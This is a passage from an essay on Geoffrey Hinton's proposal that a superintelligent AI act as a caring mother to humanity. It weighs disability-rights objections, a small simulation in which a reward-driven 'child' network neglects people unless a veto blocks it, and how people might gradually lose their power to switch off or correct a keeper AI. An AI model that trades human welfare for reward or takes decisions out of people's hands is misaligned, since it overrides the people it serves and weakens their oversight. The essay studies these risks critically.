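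Parental control is permissible partly because it ends. A good parent gives a child more control each year, and by the age of twenty she can refuse her mother's interference. Decades later she may choose her mother's nursing home. In Hinton's analogy, people are babies who would never reach that independence. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of his slides at a Toronto conference in 2026 described an AI mother that wants people to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

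He gave Zhao the closer comparison of a mother who wants the best for her disabled child, though the child will never be as smart as she is. This is less comforting than he seems to intend. Many disabled adults have had loving relatives who made all their decisions for them, and disabled people campaigned for decades against this. The UN convention on their rights, adopted in 2006, says that they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and should get support in using it. Their limited ability was a poor reason to take decisions away from them when they could have been helped to make them.

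Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, reverses the roles. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and that a child may eventually know more than the mother who raised it. The question is then whether care that a weaker teacher instils can last after the teacher has gone.

To test this, Balogh built a small simulated world in which people get thirsty. A "child" network can bring them water, replace poisoned water, or continue its own task for a reward. A "mother" network judges the child's proposed actions only during training. Simply penalising the child for neglecting people would not be safe in general. If the penalty is 50 and the child's own task is worth 10, it brings the water, but if the task comes to be worth 100, it lets someone go thirsty. Balogh instead makes care work like a side constraint, using a veto that removes unacceptable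 actions whenever an acceptable one is available, however large the reward.

Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the test world was tiny, and Balogh did not measure whether the child had become more capable than the mother. He also has no general result on whether a child would choose to keep the veto, as Hinton's proposal requires. The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, is doubtful because maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He argues that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would guarantee nothing once incentives changed.

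Even if the method worked perfectly, people would get only the care that somebody had specified. Balogh fixes the list of harms before learning begins. The list includes missing a request for water and giving someone poison, but not making someone's decisions for them. A keeper built this way could look after people extremely well while ignoring their views about how they should live.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related objection at the same Las Vegas conference. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Both sound better than being cared for like a baby, but Hinton would answer that neither can last if the machine is much smarter than we are, because we would keep our say only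 as long as it chose to listen.

BetaKit notes that Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so his proposal is best read as a fallback. If someone builds one anyway, a caring machine is better than an indifferent one. Sparrow's argument applies to the earlier choice of whether to build it.

### Which rights a kind keeper could honour

Some human rights mainly concern what happens to a person. The Universal Declaration recognises rights to life and to enough food, and forbids torture. A kind superintelligence could fulfil all of these on its own, and might do so better than states, under which hundreds of millions of people still go hungry.

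Other rights require people to have power. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that the will of the people shall be the basis of the authority of government. A keeper could hold elections and carry out whatever the voters decided, but its authority would not come from them, since it would have just as much if it cancelled the vote. Article 8 gives everyone a right to an effective remedy from a court. If the keeper took a woman's house, she could complain only to a court that it ran or could ignore. The keeper might give the house back, but only by choice, because no court could force it to.

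Freedom of speech and movement fall in between. A keeper could let people say what they liked and go where they pleased, and for most purposes that would be enough. This permission would be least satisfactory when people wanted to criticise the keeper, since they would know the keeper could silence them at any time.

People who wanted more than this would have to keep some power for themselves. They might let the machine run hospitals but not courts, for example, and keep the practical ability to switch it off. Rost thinks that limiting the machine's scope is partly a matter of good design, but warns that the pressure to widen it would never end, because the machine would be better than people at every additional job. Handing over each job might be sensible on its own, and people could give up their last effective check on the machine without ever deciding to.

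People who were well kept would have nothing to fall back on if the keeper changed. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, because governments that face voters and a free press have a strong incentive to prevent one. A kind keeper would feed people without that incentive. But if it became less kind, they would have lost the means of defending their right to food when they lost the right to vote.
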